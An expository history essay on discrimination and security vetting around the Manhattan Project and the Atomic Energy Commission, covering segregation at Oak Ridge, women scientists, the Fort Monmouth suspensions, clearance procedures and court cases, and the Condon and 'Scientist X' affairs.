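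Black workers at Oak Ridge could get only labouring and service jobs, whatever their training. *Women, minorities, and the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2015) reports that most lived in crude huts, five men or six women to a room, while white workers in similar huts lived four to a room. Black married couples could not live together. *African Americans and the Manhattan Project* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) says the women's huts stood inside a fenced compound called the Pen, where guards enforced a ten o'clock curfew. The Army had planned a village for Black families with the same kind of houses as white families, but it gave the site to white workers when the town grew faster than expected.

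The federal government chose strict segregation at Oak Ridge even though the site was a federal reservation, where federal law overrode Tennessee's segregation laws. It had a model in the work camps of the Tennessee Valley Authority, another federal body. Before the Army took the land, Black and white farmers had lived alongside each other there. Enoc Waters, who visited for the *Chicago Defender* in 1945, wrote that the government had introduced a social pattern "actually foreign to the area". He was a campaigning journalist, but the National Park Service also concludes that officials planned the inequality.

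Executive Order 8802 did little to stop this because it covered jobs, not housing. Even on jobs, officials could treat it as a quota to fill. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, the Army kept Black workers at 10 to 20% of the workforce, a range it thought would satisfy the federal committee on fair employment.

Los Alamos assigned housing by job rather than race, so a Black scientist could in principle have lived there on equal terms. Yet there is no evidence that any Black person worked at the laboratory during the war, and nobody has explained why none of the Black scientists at Chicago or Columbia went there. After 1947 the AEC owned both Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Its rules prohibited racial segregation at Los Alamos, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Celebrating Black History*. In Oak Ridge, many Black workers stayed in the huts until 1950, and the high school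 did not integrate until 1955. Because the same agency ran both towns, it is hard to attribute the difference to a lack of federal power.

Housing was a barrier in Chicago. UChicago News' *Remembering Moddie Taylor, Black scientist who worked on Manhattan Project* describes a 1944 letter attributing Taylor's nearly year-long search for a home to a housing shortage that was especially severe for Black residents. The government had not created that problem, and Taylor could at least keep his job while he looked.

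### Women on the project

Estimates of the number of women in scientific and technical posts on the Manhattan Project have risen as researchers have searched further. Herzenberg and Howes (1993), in *Women of the Manhattan Project*, counted at least 85 who helped design and build the bomb. By 1999, when they published *Their Day in the Sun*, they had found about 300, according to Lost Women of Science (2023). That is the best count of named women, but the total depends on who is included. Howes has said that adding the women who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos and the technicians at Chicago gives "huge numbers".

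The book reports that in October 1944 about 200 women worked in Los Alamos's technical area, hospital and schools, where they made up roughly 30% of the staff. Only about 20 were scientists and 50 were technicians, and the rest were mostly secretaries, teachers and nurses. Wellerstein contrasts the bomb project with the Apollo space programme, in which women were 3% of NASA's scientists and engineers in 1965. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the 30% includes secretaries and nurses. He argues more convincingly that a desperate shortage of scientists opened jobs to women during the war, and that many of those jobs closed to them again once the shortage eased.

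Some women reached important technical work by unusual routes. Katharine Way, a nuclear physicist teaching in Tennessee, heard rumours of a big project in Chicago, telephoned her former supervisor John Wheeler and talked her way in. She worked out how fission products affect a reactor, and travelled to Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos for her work when many scientists could not learn where the other sites were. Leona Woods, who was 23, was the only woman on Fermi's team when the first reactor started up in December 1942. She had helped build the instruments that measured its neutrons.

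Chien-Shiung Wu, who was born in China, finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 1940 and then taught at Smith, a women's college, before joining the wartime project at Columbia. When the Hanford reactors began losing power, Fermi telephoned her, and Wellerstein credits her with identifying the cause as xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons. Her Chinese birth did not keep her out of the project, although other Chinese-born scientists came under suspicion within a few years. In 1975 she became the first woman to lead the American Physical Society.

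None of these women ran a laboratory or a major division. The College Board's *Women Scientists of the Manhattan Project* says that women worked on almost every aspect of the bomb but none rose to a high-level position, which it attributes to prevailing attitudes. The Army didn't need a rule to keep women out of leadership, because the project drew its leaders from senior professors, almost all of whom were men.

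### Fort Monmouth

Fort Monmouth in New Jersey was the Army Signal Corps' centre for radar and electronics. In 1953 Senator Joseph McCarthy held hearings there on alleged communist infiltration, and the Army suspended 42 civilian employees, most of them engineers. Of the 42, 38 were Jewish, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *McCarthy's Conduct of Fort Monmouth Hearings Hit in Bar Report*.

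Other counts differ slightly. One newspaper reported 45 employees suspended, of whom 41 were thought to be Jewish. The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Man Claims Monmouth Case Handled Unfairly* probably explains the higher total. In the spring of 1954, it reported that 21 employees were suspended and another 24 had lost their clearance but kept their jobs. The Yale instructor who studied the cases called the second group, who could not see secret work, a "leper colony".

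The proportion of Jews among those suspended is the most striking evidence of bias, but it needs to be compared with the proportion among the whole staff. The New Jersey Jewish News' *When ‘Red Scare’ came to Fort Monmouth* recounts that the fort grew during the war from 150 people to more than 14,000, many of them Jewish scientists from New York colleges. A fair process could therefore have suspended many Jews. But for 90% of the people it suspended to be Jewish, nearly everyone at risk of suspension would have had to be Jewish.

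Will Maslow of the American Jewish Congress also testified to a Senate subcommittee that prejudice had played a part, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Nature of U.S. Security Program Permits Anti-Semitism, Maslow Says*. A security officer accused of anti-Jewish bias had lost his post after Jewish groups complained. Maslow spoke for one of those groups, and the officer's removal under pressure does not prove the accusation. The Army, which was judging its own conduct, found no basis for the charge of bias.

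Some of the suspicion had a real basis, because Julius Rosenberg, who was executed for espionage in June 1953, had worked for the Signal Corps. In Moment's *The Other Rosenbergs* (2011), the historian David Oshinsky calls his hiring an enormous security breach. Investigators looked for people with similar backgrounds and associations. The charges included attending a benefit for Russian children, belonging to a suspect union local and supporting the American Labor Party, according to the Monmouth Timeline's *Tail Gunner Joe Sets His Sights on Fort Monmouth*. Such associations were common among left-leaning Jewish New Yorkers of that generation, so officers who felt no hostility to Jews could still have suspended many of them. That may account for much of the 90%, though some officers may also have been prejudiced.

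The cases were weak. One physicist, Allan Weisner, was suspended and reinstated three times over doubts about his father's loyalty. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Army Says No Basis for ADL Bias Charge in Monmouth Cases* quotes the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, as concluding that "malicious rumor and the most careless hearsay" could lead to someone losing a clearance. The Army eventually reinstated 40 of the 42, and the other two resigned.

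### Kameny and the blackmail argument

Wellerstein estimates that even if only 1% of the half a million people on the bomb project were gay, that would be about 5,000 people, nearly all of whom must have hidden it. Psychiatrists then classed homosexuality as a disorder, and homosexual acts were crimes throughout the United States. By the late 1940s, officials treated homosexuality as a serious security risk. In 1953, Executive Order 10450 listed "sexual perversion" among the things that counted against a federal employee.

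The Army Map Service dismissed Frank Kameny, an astronomer with a Harvard doctorate, in late 1957, a few months after he started work there. Investigators had learned of his 1956 arrest in San Francisco and asked about his sex life, which he refused to discuss. The Civil Service Commission then barred him from all federal employment, although nobody had accused him of disloyalty or of mishandling secrets.

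The usual justification for excluding homosexual employees was the risk of blackmail. A homosexual employee could lose his job and go to prison if exposed, so a foreign agent who found out could demand secrets in return for silence. A Senate subcommittee under Clyde Hoey endorsed the argument in 1950, but its report named no American who had given up secrets this way. Its main example was Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian intelligence officer who had died in 1913.

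Soviet agents did try such blackmail. In the mid-1950s they photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, with other men, and he spied for them until his arrest in 1962. They tried it on the American columnist Joseph Alsop in 1957. Alsop refused and told American officials what had happened, so the Soviets had much less to threaten him with.

The danger was therefore real, but the government's policy made it worse. An employee who would lose his career by confessing had a strong reason to give in to a blackmailer. The blackmail argument was especially weak against Kameny, because the Army already knew about him and he later fought his dismissal openly. He appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in 1961. The Civil Service Commission did not drop its ban on homosexual employees until 1975.

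## How did the government decide after 1945 whether a scientist could be trusted?

The FBI investigated the scientist, and Atomic Energy Commission officials then evaluated its report. They had to refuse clearance unless they were satisfied that the scientist would not endanger the country. Scientists under suspicion gradually won written charges, a hearing, an appeal and a limited right to question their accusers, but never the right to have a court decide whether they deserved trust.

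### The form and the investigation

A physicist whom the University of California wanted to hire for secret work at Los Alamos at the end of 1950 first filled in a Personnel Security Questionnaire, which asked about loyalty and personal history. Y-12 publishes an account of the form, though its historian could not trace the account's source. According to this account, one of Groves's intelligence officers created the form, and another named three levels of clearance after the letters in "PSQ". P was for workers who would see no Restricted Data, S for frequent visitors, and Q for people who would handle the secrets. Only Q required a full background investigation by the FBI.

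Agents interviewed people who knew the physicist, searched government files and reported to the Commission. Staff at the Commission's local office then looked for "derogatory information", meaning anything in the file that counted against the physicist, proven or not. If they found none, the physicist got the clearance. If they found something minor, a second reader checked it, and the physicist usually still got the clearance. The office could also invite the physicist to an informal interview, which sometimes cleared up a misunderstanding before it became a formal case. Serious reports went to the director of security in Washington.

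From 1948 the Commission's local managers could grant a clearance themselves, but only the General Manager, who ran the agency from day to day, could refuse one.

### What counted as derogatory

The Atomic Energy Commission first published its criteria in January 1949 and revised them in November 1950. The revised list, printed in a report to Congress (Atomic Energy Commission, 1951), has two parts.

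Category A covered facts that created a presumption of risk. Four applied to the scientist's husband or wife as well as to the scientist: spying or sabotage, association with foreign agents, advocating violent revolution, and belonging to an organisation that the Attorney General had listed as subversive. Members of a listed organisation could escape the presumption if they had left when the government named it, or had otherwise rejected its aims. The other five applied only to the scientist: lying on the questionnaire, seriously breaking security rules, serious mental illness without evidence of a cure, habitual crime, and addiction to alcohol or drugs.

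Category B covered facts that officials had to weigh. These included a "sympathetic interest" in communist or fascist ideas and links with groups that communists had founded as fronts or infiltrated. A relative in a hostile country counted if the scientist's own views matched a "subversive" line. Refusing military service in wartime counted unless the objection was clearly religious. Homosexuality appeared in the same item as dishonesty and gross carelessness with secrets.

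The rule on friends was the broadest. It counted a close association with anyone who had subversive interests and associations against a scientist, and it defined "close" as sharing a home, visiting frequently, or communicating frequently by any means. A physicist could therefore come under suspicion for writing regularly to a friend who was suspect partly because of his own associations. A friendship interrupted by distance still counted if the two were likely to meet again.

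The Commission asked officials to make an "over-all, common-sense judgment" that considered favourable facts too, rather than add up these items mechanically. But a manager could also treat something as derogatory that was not on the list, so no physicist could read the criteria and be sure of passing.

### The letter, the board and the decision

When officials could not settle their doubts informally, the local manager or a deputy gave the physicist a letter describing the allegations in as much detail as security allowed. The physicist had ten days to answer in writing and say whether he would attend a hearing. Anyone who missed the deadline lost the right to a hearing, and the manager made a recommendation from the file alone. The manager also decided, after consulting the employer, whether someone already on the staff could keep working in the meantime.

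A physicist who answered went before a Personnel Security Board of three people. The manager chose them, mostly from employees of the Commission and its contractors, and tried to include someone who knew the physicist's field. The physicist had 72 hours to object to a member for bias, and the same manager ruled on any objection.

Under the rules, board members were to avoid "the attitude of a prosecutor" and treat the hearing as an inquiry. The physicist could bring a lawyer, call witnesses and hear all the evidence given in the room. But the board also had the FBI's reports, which the rules forbade it to show either of them. It could ask the manager to produce a hostile witness for questioning, though, according to the rules, the need to protect sources might make this impossible. Members could give hearsay whatever weight they thought it deserved. They could also hold it against a physicist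 who chose not to testify.

The burden of proof fell on the physicist. The members had to recommend refusal unless they could find that a clearance "will not endanger the common defense and security", even when the evidence was inconclusive.

The board voted by majority and gave written reasons for believing or rejecting each allegation. The manager then reviewed the record and collected information on how refusing clearance would affect the atomic energy programme. The physicist could not see this information. If the manager recommended refusal, the physicist received a copy of the manager's findings and had five days to ask for a review. The Personnel Security Review Board in Washington read the whole record and advised the General Manager, who made the final decision. In Oppenheimer's case the commissioners made the final decision themselves, as their statement of June 1954 shows (Atomic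 Energy Commission, 1954).

Collecting that information turned Groves's wartime practice into a written rule. Under the criteria, officials also had to weigh possible risks against "the cost to the program of not having his services". A new graduate could not check how little the manager thought the programme would lose without him.

### The Blewetts, Vought and Oak Ridge

The physicists John and Hildred Blewett had both worked on secret projects during the war. In 1946 the new Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island invited them to join its staff. Their research would be unclassified, but they still needed clearances. The FBI questioned them at length about their politics and associations, according to a review of Jessica Wang's book *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* (1999).

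David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, heard about the case and complained in his diary about what investigators "solemnly reported" as derogatory. One example was a scientist's contribution, ten years earlier, to the defence of the Scottsboro boys, nine Black teenagers whom Alabama had prosecuted on false rape charges. Communists had organised much of that defence, which explains the FBI's interest. Another example was a belief in international control of atomic energy, which was American policy in 1946 and which Lilienthal had helped to draft.

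The Blewetts did go to Brookhaven, where they helped design its accelerators. The Commission let them through, but their case shows how widely it screened scientists, because their research contained no secrets to leak.

Robert Vought, a young physicist from the University of Pennsylvania, had a hearing in 1948. *A State of Rumor* (Wang, 2016) recounts that much of the discussion concerned a 1945 seminar series at the university, in which Vought and other physicists had tried to work out the science of the bomb without access to the project's secrets. The letter listing the charges against him did not mention the seminars, so he had to defend himself on a subject he had been given no reason to prepare for. The 1950 rules dealt with this problem by telling boards to ask for an amended letter when new matters came up, and to allow the physicist extra time if needed.

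Vought won his case, but only after he had taken a job outside the Commission's control. In February 1949 its security director wrote to him that employing him on secret work "would not have endangered the common defense and security". Wang notes that in later years Vought would not have had a hearing, because his new job would have made his case moot.

The hearings were closed, so other scientists had little idea of what a letter of charges contained. Several people at Oak Ridge faced charges in 1947 and 1948, and the local scientists' association published the charges in its security bulletin. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprinted them in July 1948 with a report on the hearings, which let physicists elsewhere see what sort of accusation might end a colleague's job.

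### From "disloyal" to "security risk"

The loyalty test for all federal employees had a separate origin in complaints in Congress that the government was too slow to remove communists, according to Wulf's *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (1976). An earlier search had found very few. Investigators reviewed several thousand complaints, departments dismissed 36 people, and in 1942 an official committee called the results "utterly disproportionate" to the effort.

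President Truman's Executive Order 9835, of 21 March 1947, barred people from federal jobs if there were reasonable grounds to believe they were disloyal. The evidence could include spying, leaking documents, advocating violent revolution, or "sympathetic association" with a group on the Attorney General's list. Investigators searched the files of the FBI, local police, universities, former employers and the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC), which investigated suspected communists.

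In April 1951 Truman changed the test to whether there was reasonable doubt about a person's loyalty. Two years later President Eisenhower replaced the programme with Executive Order 10450, which required employment to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The table compares these tests with the one in the Atomic Energy Act.

| Rule | Who had to pass | Test | If the evidence was inconclusive |
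|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Anyone seeking access to Restricted Data | Access will not endanger defence or security | Refusal |
| Truman's order, 1947 | Civilian federal employees and applicants | No reasonable grounds to believe the person disloyal | The person kept the job |
| Truman's amendment, 1951 | The same | No reasonable doubt about loyalty | Probably dismissal |
| Eisenhower's order, 1953 | The same | Employment clearly consistent with national security | Dismissal |

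Under Eisenhower's order, a person could now also be dismissed for heavy drinking, drug addiction, mental illness, "immoral" conduct, "sexual perversion", or anything that might expose him to pressure. Agencies no longer had to rely on the Attorney General's list and could apparently draw up their own. In October 1953 Eisenhower also made it a ground for dismissal to invoke the constitutional right against self-incrimination before a congressional committee.

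A committee of the National Security Council had advised that a security test should apply only to sensitive jobs, but the programme's drafters applied it to every job. As a result, even a clerk with no access to secrets could be classed as a security risk. The administration then announced that it had removed large numbers of "security risks", and implied that they were communists. A Senate committee concluded that only a small percentage had lost their jobs for disloyalty. A commission set up by Congress in 1955 called the programme "neither fish nor fowl" and recommended returning to a test of loyalty, with separate, ordinary procedures for employees who drank or did poor work.

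In the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer, one commissioner shared DuBridge's regret that people now took "security risk" to mean disloyalty.

Eisenhower's order changed less for atomic scientists than for other federal workers. The Atomic Energy Commission had judged character and associations as well as loyalty since 1947, and its 1950 criteria already covered alcohol, mental illness and homosexuality. In effect, the order extended this kind of test to the whole civil service.

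### How many people did the system turn away?

The Atomic Energy Commission reported that about 200,000 people were investigated between January 1947 and the end of 1950, including the entire staff it inherited from the Army. The Commission reviewed some 2,300 of these cases further and cleared about 700. The other roughly 1,600 resigned, lost their jobs before a decision, or were refused clearance. They made up 0.8% of everyone investigated but about 70% of those reviewed further.

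The Commission did not say how many of the 1,600 it had formally refused, which matters because a physicist with a letter of charges had good reasons to leave quietly. A hearing meant finding a lawyer and perhaps going months without work, while a university post might still be open to someone with no refusal on record. Officials also had reasons to prefer quiet departures. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, which covers the 1954 decision, includes one official's explanation that the Commission could have let Oppenheimer's consulting contract lapse and stopped using him. The official rejected the idea because laboratories would still have wanted to know whether they could consult Oppenheimer on secret work, but few physicists were important enough for anyone to press that question.

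Some cases ended even earlier. If a report raised doubts about a recruit's character or habits, some local security offices would ask the employer whether it still wanted the clearance. If the employer said no, the case was closed without anyone having to refuse the clearance. Washington later stopped offices from doing this without its permission.

Records from Holmes & Narver, a contractor that recruited staff for the Commission's work in the Pacific, show that many cases ended without a decision. Between January 1949 and June 1951, its recruits received about 2,900 Q clearances and 4,100 of the lower P approvals. Another 1,500 cases ended in neither a clearance nor a formal refusal. Some of those people had failed a medical examination or withdrawn for ordinary reasons, and nobody can now tell how many of the 1,500 were security cases.

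Truman's loyalty programme kept better figures. Wulf reports that investigators referred 26,236 people to loyalty boards between 1947 and 1953:

- 18,279 received favourable decisions or were still waiting when the programme ended.
- 6,828 withdrew their applications.
- 569 went to the Army for handling under separate security laws.
- 560 lost their jobs or failed to get one on loyalty grounds.

Withdrawals outnumbered refusals by twelve to one. The programme excluded between about 2% of the people referred to the boards, if none of the withdrawals were responses to the inquiry, and about 28%, if all of them were.

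Even the higher figure leaves out scientists who never applied. Some able researchers refused to advise the Commission because it demanded a full clearance even for subjects such as general genetics, where they saw no need for one. They expected to pass but objected to the procedure. The graduate students who told Livingston in 1954 that they would take lower pay to avoid a clearance would not have appeared in any count either.

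### Rumour or privilege?

Wang argues that the clearance system depended on rumour. It looked like a modern bureaucracy, with standard forms, written criteria and several levels of review, but much of its information was gossip from confidential informants. She compares it with nineteenth-century credit agencies, which turned local talk about merchants into written records that strangers relied on.

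The Commission's own rules support much of her case. Boards could accept hearsay, and the scientist, who was best placed to correct a false story, could not read the report that contained it, so a mistake about a name or a date might survive every stage. But a board had to say which allegations it believed and why, and about 700 people got their clearances after further inquiry. The system could reject a rumour, but usually only after the scientist had spent months under suspicion.

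Defenders of the system replied that a clearance is a privilege. They argued that no citizen has a right to know how a bomb works, so a refusal takes away nothing that belonged to the person, and the safeguards of a criminal trial do not apply. A *Saturday Evening Post* editorial of 1959 was titled "There is No 'Right' to Work on a Secret Job". Defenders also thought it was far worse to clear a spy, who might give away a weapon, than to wrongly refuse a physicist, who could find other work. They added that informants would stop talking if the FBI named them.

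This argument is strong for a post designing weapons, but much weaker for work like the Blewetts', where there was no secret to protect. It also assumes that other work was available, which was often untrue in nuclear physics. The Commission told board members to decide as "practical men of affairs" would in running their own lives. But a lodger whom a landlord turns away because of a rumour can look for another room, whereas a nuclear physicist might have nowhere else to work.

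### What the accused won

The Army had removed people from the bomb project without a hearing. The Commission began to change this in May 1947, when it first used a temporary review board. In July it appointed five prominent citizens to advise on cases and standards. From April 1948, people already in the programme had a right to written charges, a lawyer and a hearing. Applicants did not get these rights until September 1950. Before then, officials could reject applicants based on the FBI's report, and those rejected could not appeal.

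Scientists had pressed for fairer treatment throughout this period. The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had helped found, set up a Scientists' Committee on Loyalty Problems. According to *Science and Security*, the federation's committees published the security rules and compiled case histories so that an accused scientist could learn how earlier cases had gone. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the scientists' efforts, because the Commission was also learning from its own mistakes.

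Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of Wang's book, describes her criticism of the scientists' approach. In 1946 they had successfully campaigned in public for civilian control of atomic energy. As the Cold War deepened, they turned to private negotiation for limited goals. This seemed to soften the purge at first, but in the long run it made them lose their influence over security policy. Most accused scientists defended themselves by insisting that they were loyal, which implicitly accepted the government's right to question their loyalty.

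Some scientists still protested openly. In January 1955, six months after the Oppenheimer decision, the Federation of American Scientists (1955) reported in *Security Program Under Attack* that "alarm and resentment" over the security system had broken out at a large scientific meeting in Berkeley. Protests there were competing with the scientific sessions for headlines.

The two most important court victories went to people outside nuclear physics. One was Kendrick Cole, a food and drug inspector who had lost his federal job over alleged communist associations. In *Cole v. Young* (1956), the Supreme Court held that the law behind Eisenhower's order allowed summary dismissal only from jobs that affected national security. Wulf says the decision nullified the attempt to use the order to run a loyalty programme for non-sensitive posts. This helped government scientists doing open research,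 but not anyone who needed secret information to do the job.

William Greene was an engineer at a private firm with military contracts. The Defense Department took away his clearance because of past associations with communists, relying on statements from people he never had a chance to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised the department to deny him that chance. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution gave him a right to question them. The government could therefore respond with clearer rules, which Eisenhower issued in a February 1960 executive order covering contractors' employees.

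The AEC introduced new rules in 1962. Wulf, a security officer at the Commission who may have been inclined to think well of it, says it became the first agency to let both employees and applicants confront their accusers. The government now presented its case first, and the scientist or a lawyer could cross-examine anyone who had made a damaging statement on a disputed point. But an agency head could protect a confidential intelligence informant by certifying that exposure would seriously harm the national interest, and a witness could stay away because of illness or for another reason the Commission accepted. In those cases the scientist got a summary of the evidence, and the board had to take into account that nobody had cross-examined its source.

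### What judges will not review

These gains were procedural and left open whether a judge could look at the same file and decide that the officials had been wrong about the person. The Supreme Court largely ruled that out in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and a past drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could check whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had refused it, and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures. But the board could not decide for itself whether Egan was a risk. The Court reasoned that this meant predicting his behaviour,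 and that an outside body had neither the expertise to do so nor the authority, unless Congress granted it.

In a second case that year, *Webster v. Doe*, the Court did allow a gay man dismissed by the Central Intelligence Agency to argue that the agency had violated his constitutional rights. Since then, people who lose their clearances have had a better chance in court if they claim discrimination or punishment for their opinions than if they argue that officials misjudged them.

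In 1995 President Clinton set common rules for access to secrets across the government. They guaranteed a written explanation and an appeal, and they banned discrimination based on sexual orientation. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the nuclear weapons laboratories, amended its procedures to match in *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2001). The basic idea had changed little since 1950. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, still called the decision a "common-sense" judgement in *Application of the criteria* (2013), part of the Code of Federal Regulations.

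In 2017 the Director of National Intelligence issued guidelines for the whole government on who may have access to its secrets. They list thirteen areas of concern, including allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drugs, alcohol and misuse of computers. Each comes with facts that can reduce the concern, such as the passage of time or successful treatment. Left-wing reading and support for trade unions are no longer grounds for suspicion, and homosexuality is not on the list. Officials must still resolve any doubt against the applicant. The guidelines don't cover unclassified work, so an AI company vetting its own staff for such work is free to use other standards.

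In 2025 President Trump used clearances in a way earlier cases had barely tested. On his first day back in office, he ordered the clearances of about fifty former officials revoked. Nearly all had signed a 2020 letter suggesting that a news story damaging to his opponent might be Russian disinformation. In August the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that another 37 current and former officials would lose theirs. The president also targeted law firms that had represented his opponents or employed people he disliked.

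Four of the firms sued. In May 2025 a federal judge, Beryl Howell, struck down the order against Perkins Coie, including its instruction to suspend the clearances of the firm's staff. Three other judges ruled for the other three firms, and the government appealed. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers, sued separately after Trump removed his clearance by name. In December 2025 another federal judge, Amir Ali, temporarily blocked the removal.

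The government argued in these cases that *Egan* barred judges from reviewing its decisions. The judges replied that *Egan* bars them only from reviewing an official's assessment of whether a particular person can keep secrets, and that no official had made one. If other courts accept that distinction, it will help people who lose a clearance because the president dislikes them or their employer. But a scientist will still be unable to challenge in court an official's decision, after reading their file, that their trustworthiness is in doubt.

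## Why were prominent physicists, Oppenheimer among them, investigated and removed?

Edward Condon and J. Robert Oppenheimer became targets mainly because they had influence over atomic policy and used it in ways that powerful people disliked. Their opponents then searched old files for signs of disloyalty. They found almost nothing on Condon, but they found that Oppenheimer had years of friendships with communists and had lied to Army intelligence. The decision against Oppenheimer is therefore easier to defend than the way officials reached it. The younger physicists from Berkeley had no comparable influence. Investigators pursued them because of their communist ties and a conversation picked up by a hidden microphone in 1943.

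### Condon, the "weakest link"

Condon left Los Alamos in 1943 after six weeks. According to AAI's *Immunology and Culture*, he accepted fingerprinting and interviews before hiring, but resigned over stricter practices such as compartmentalisation. Wang recounts that he and Groves also quarrelled about living conditions. In 1945 Condon planned to attend a celebration at the Russian Academy of Sciences, but the bomb project's security officers revoked his passport at the last minute. They did not question his loyalty, but the incident later gave his enemies material for insinuation.

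That autumn Condon became director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's laboratory for measurement. He was soon advising the Senate committee behind the 1946 Atomic Energy Act. Representative J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey Republican on HUAC, bitterly opposed civilian control of atomic energy. In June 1946, as the House took up the bill, HUAC began investigating politically active scientists at Oak Ridge. Thomas then attacked Condon and other supporters of the bill on the House floor, and brought up the passport.

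The bill passed anyway. But the Republicans won the House that November, and Thomas became chairman of a committee that most congressmen disliked. He needed a case that would raise its standing. In March 1947 he gave the *Washington Times-Herald* material on Condon. In June he published a magazine article portraying the American-Soviet Science Society, to which Condon belonged, as a channel for atomic espionage. The society exchanged scientific information that was already public.

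On 1 March 1948 HUAC called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". The committee noted that the Atomic Energy Commission had not yet cleared him, but this was only because the Commission had a backlog. It cited his contacts with foreigners and his membership of the society. It also quoted a letter in which FBI director J. Edgar Hoover told the Secretary of Commerce that Condon had been in contact with someone a confessed Soviet agent had accused of spying. The committee left out the next sentence, in which Hoover said there was no evidence connecting those contacts with espionage. The Commerce Department apparently leaked the missing sentence to the press.

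HUAC never accused Condon of breaking a law or a rule, so he had little to rebut. He remarked privately, "If you say I've got a wart on my nose, I can deny it," but said that a man called one of the ugliest in town could only argue that he was really quite pretty.

Many scientists quickly defended Condon. The American Physical Society issued a statement within four days, and the National Academy of Sciences followed in May. About 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, endorsed a dinner in his honour. The council of the American Mathematical Society expressed "grave concern" about HUAC's methods. *Mathematicians Confront Political Tests*, a history of that society during the Red Scare, calls the case against him "almost comically weak". The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that year and said it had "no question whatever" about his loyalty.

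HUAC still gained from the affair. Truman had forbidden departments to give Congress their loyalty files, which let the committee suggest that he was hiding evidence about Condon. The House also voted HUAC a record $200,000 for 1949, twice its previous budget. Thomas, however, went to prison for padding his office payroll.

Condon's clearance did not end the investigations. In 1951 another HUAC member revived the charges, while the Commerce Department reopened his case under Truman's stricter loyalty standard. He left for a better-paid job at Corning Glass Works. HUAC finally gave him a hearing in September 1952, and six hours of questions turned up nothing new. In June 1954 he received clearance for a Navy project at Corning. In October, after the *Washington Post* reported the clearance, the Secretary of the Navy revoked it, and Vice President Nixon, campaigning in Montana, took credit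 for the revocation.

Four boards had cleared Condon by then. At first he was ready to face a fifth, but in December he gave up rather than accept "a potentially indefinite series of reviews and re-reviews". New York University withdrew a job offer amid rumours that hiring him would cost it federal money. In 1956 he became head of physics at Washington University in St Louis, where Arthur Compton had a record of hiring scientists whom anti-communists had driven out. His colleagues' support had helped him win every review, but each time a new rule, job or election reopened his case.

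### The search for "Scientist X"

In September 1948 HUAC published a report claiming that an unnamed "Scientist X" had given a "complicated formula" to a communist agent in March 1943, the month Joseph Weinberg was recorded talking with the party official Steve Nelson. The government could not easily prosecute Weinberg because, according to an FBI memo quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Ten*, the only evidence of espionage came from a microphone and wiretap at Nelson's home. But a congressional committee could hold a hearing without admissible evidence. In 1949 HUAC named Weinberg as Scientist X and questioned him, along with friends who might incriminate him.

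Three of these physicists had belonged to a communist-backed union of engineers and technicians, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *HUAC and the Manhattan Project* (2016).

| Physicist | Communist ties | Response to HUAC | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Weinberg | Active in party circles; recorded discussing the project with Nelson | Admitted nothing | Lost his post at Minnesota; several years without academic work |
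| David Bohm | Party member; union member | Refused to answer | Lost his post at Princeton; moved to Brazil in 1951 |
| Rossi Lomanitz | Party member; union member | Refused to answer | Lost his post at Fisk; worked as a day labourer, later taught again |
| Bernard Peters | Union member; party membership disputed | Answered, and denied membership | Kept his post at Rochester; moved to India in 1951, then Denmark |
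| Frank Oppenheimer | Party member, 1937–41 | Admitted his own membership | Lost his post at Minnesota; ran a cattle ranch |

The museum counts Peters among the party members, but he told HUAC that he had never joined in Europe or America.

The courts convicted none of the five. Prosecutors charged Bohm and Lomanitz with contempt of Congress in 1950 for refusing to answer, and lost both cases. They charged Weinberg with perjury in 1952 and lost again, because they could not use the recording. Employers punished the men instead. Lomanitz, who described his blacklisting in an interview with Mullet (2001), ended up living with his wife in a one-room shack outside Oklahoma City. He had built it from airplane engine crates with $40 of her unemployment pay, and it had no electricity or running water.

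Physicists who appeared before the committee risked their careers however they answered. Bohm and Lomanitz kept silent and lost their jobs. Frank Oppenheimer, Robert's younger brother, told the truth about his past and lost his job within an hour of the hearing. He had publicly denied his Communist Party membership two years earlier, so the university also had its own complaint against him. He didn't find another university post for ten years, and he later founded the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco. Peters did best at first, mainly because Alan Valentine, the president of Rochester, supported him. But the State Department obstructed the foreign travel he needed to study cosmic rays, so he left for a research institute in India and later gave up his American citizenship.

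### Did it matter that they were theorists?

Investigators pursued theoretical physicists more often than any other group of scientists, according to *“Atomic Secrets,” Physicists, and the Cold War* (Kaiser, 2007), which counts more than a dozen cases between 1948 and 1954. This is odd, because theorists were a tiny part of a bomb project that employed over 125,000 people and depended just as much on chemists, metallurgists and engineers.

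Kaiser's explanation is that Americans changed their minds about what the "atomic secret" was. Until 1948, politicians and journalists who believed there was a secret usually thought it was industrial know-how, such as how to handle raw materials or run a separation plant. Henry Smyth, the physicist who wrote the official account of the project, told readers of *Life* that no formula on a slip of paper could give the bomb away. After HUAC's report on Scientist X, the press increasingly described the secret as a formula or blueprint that one person could carry.

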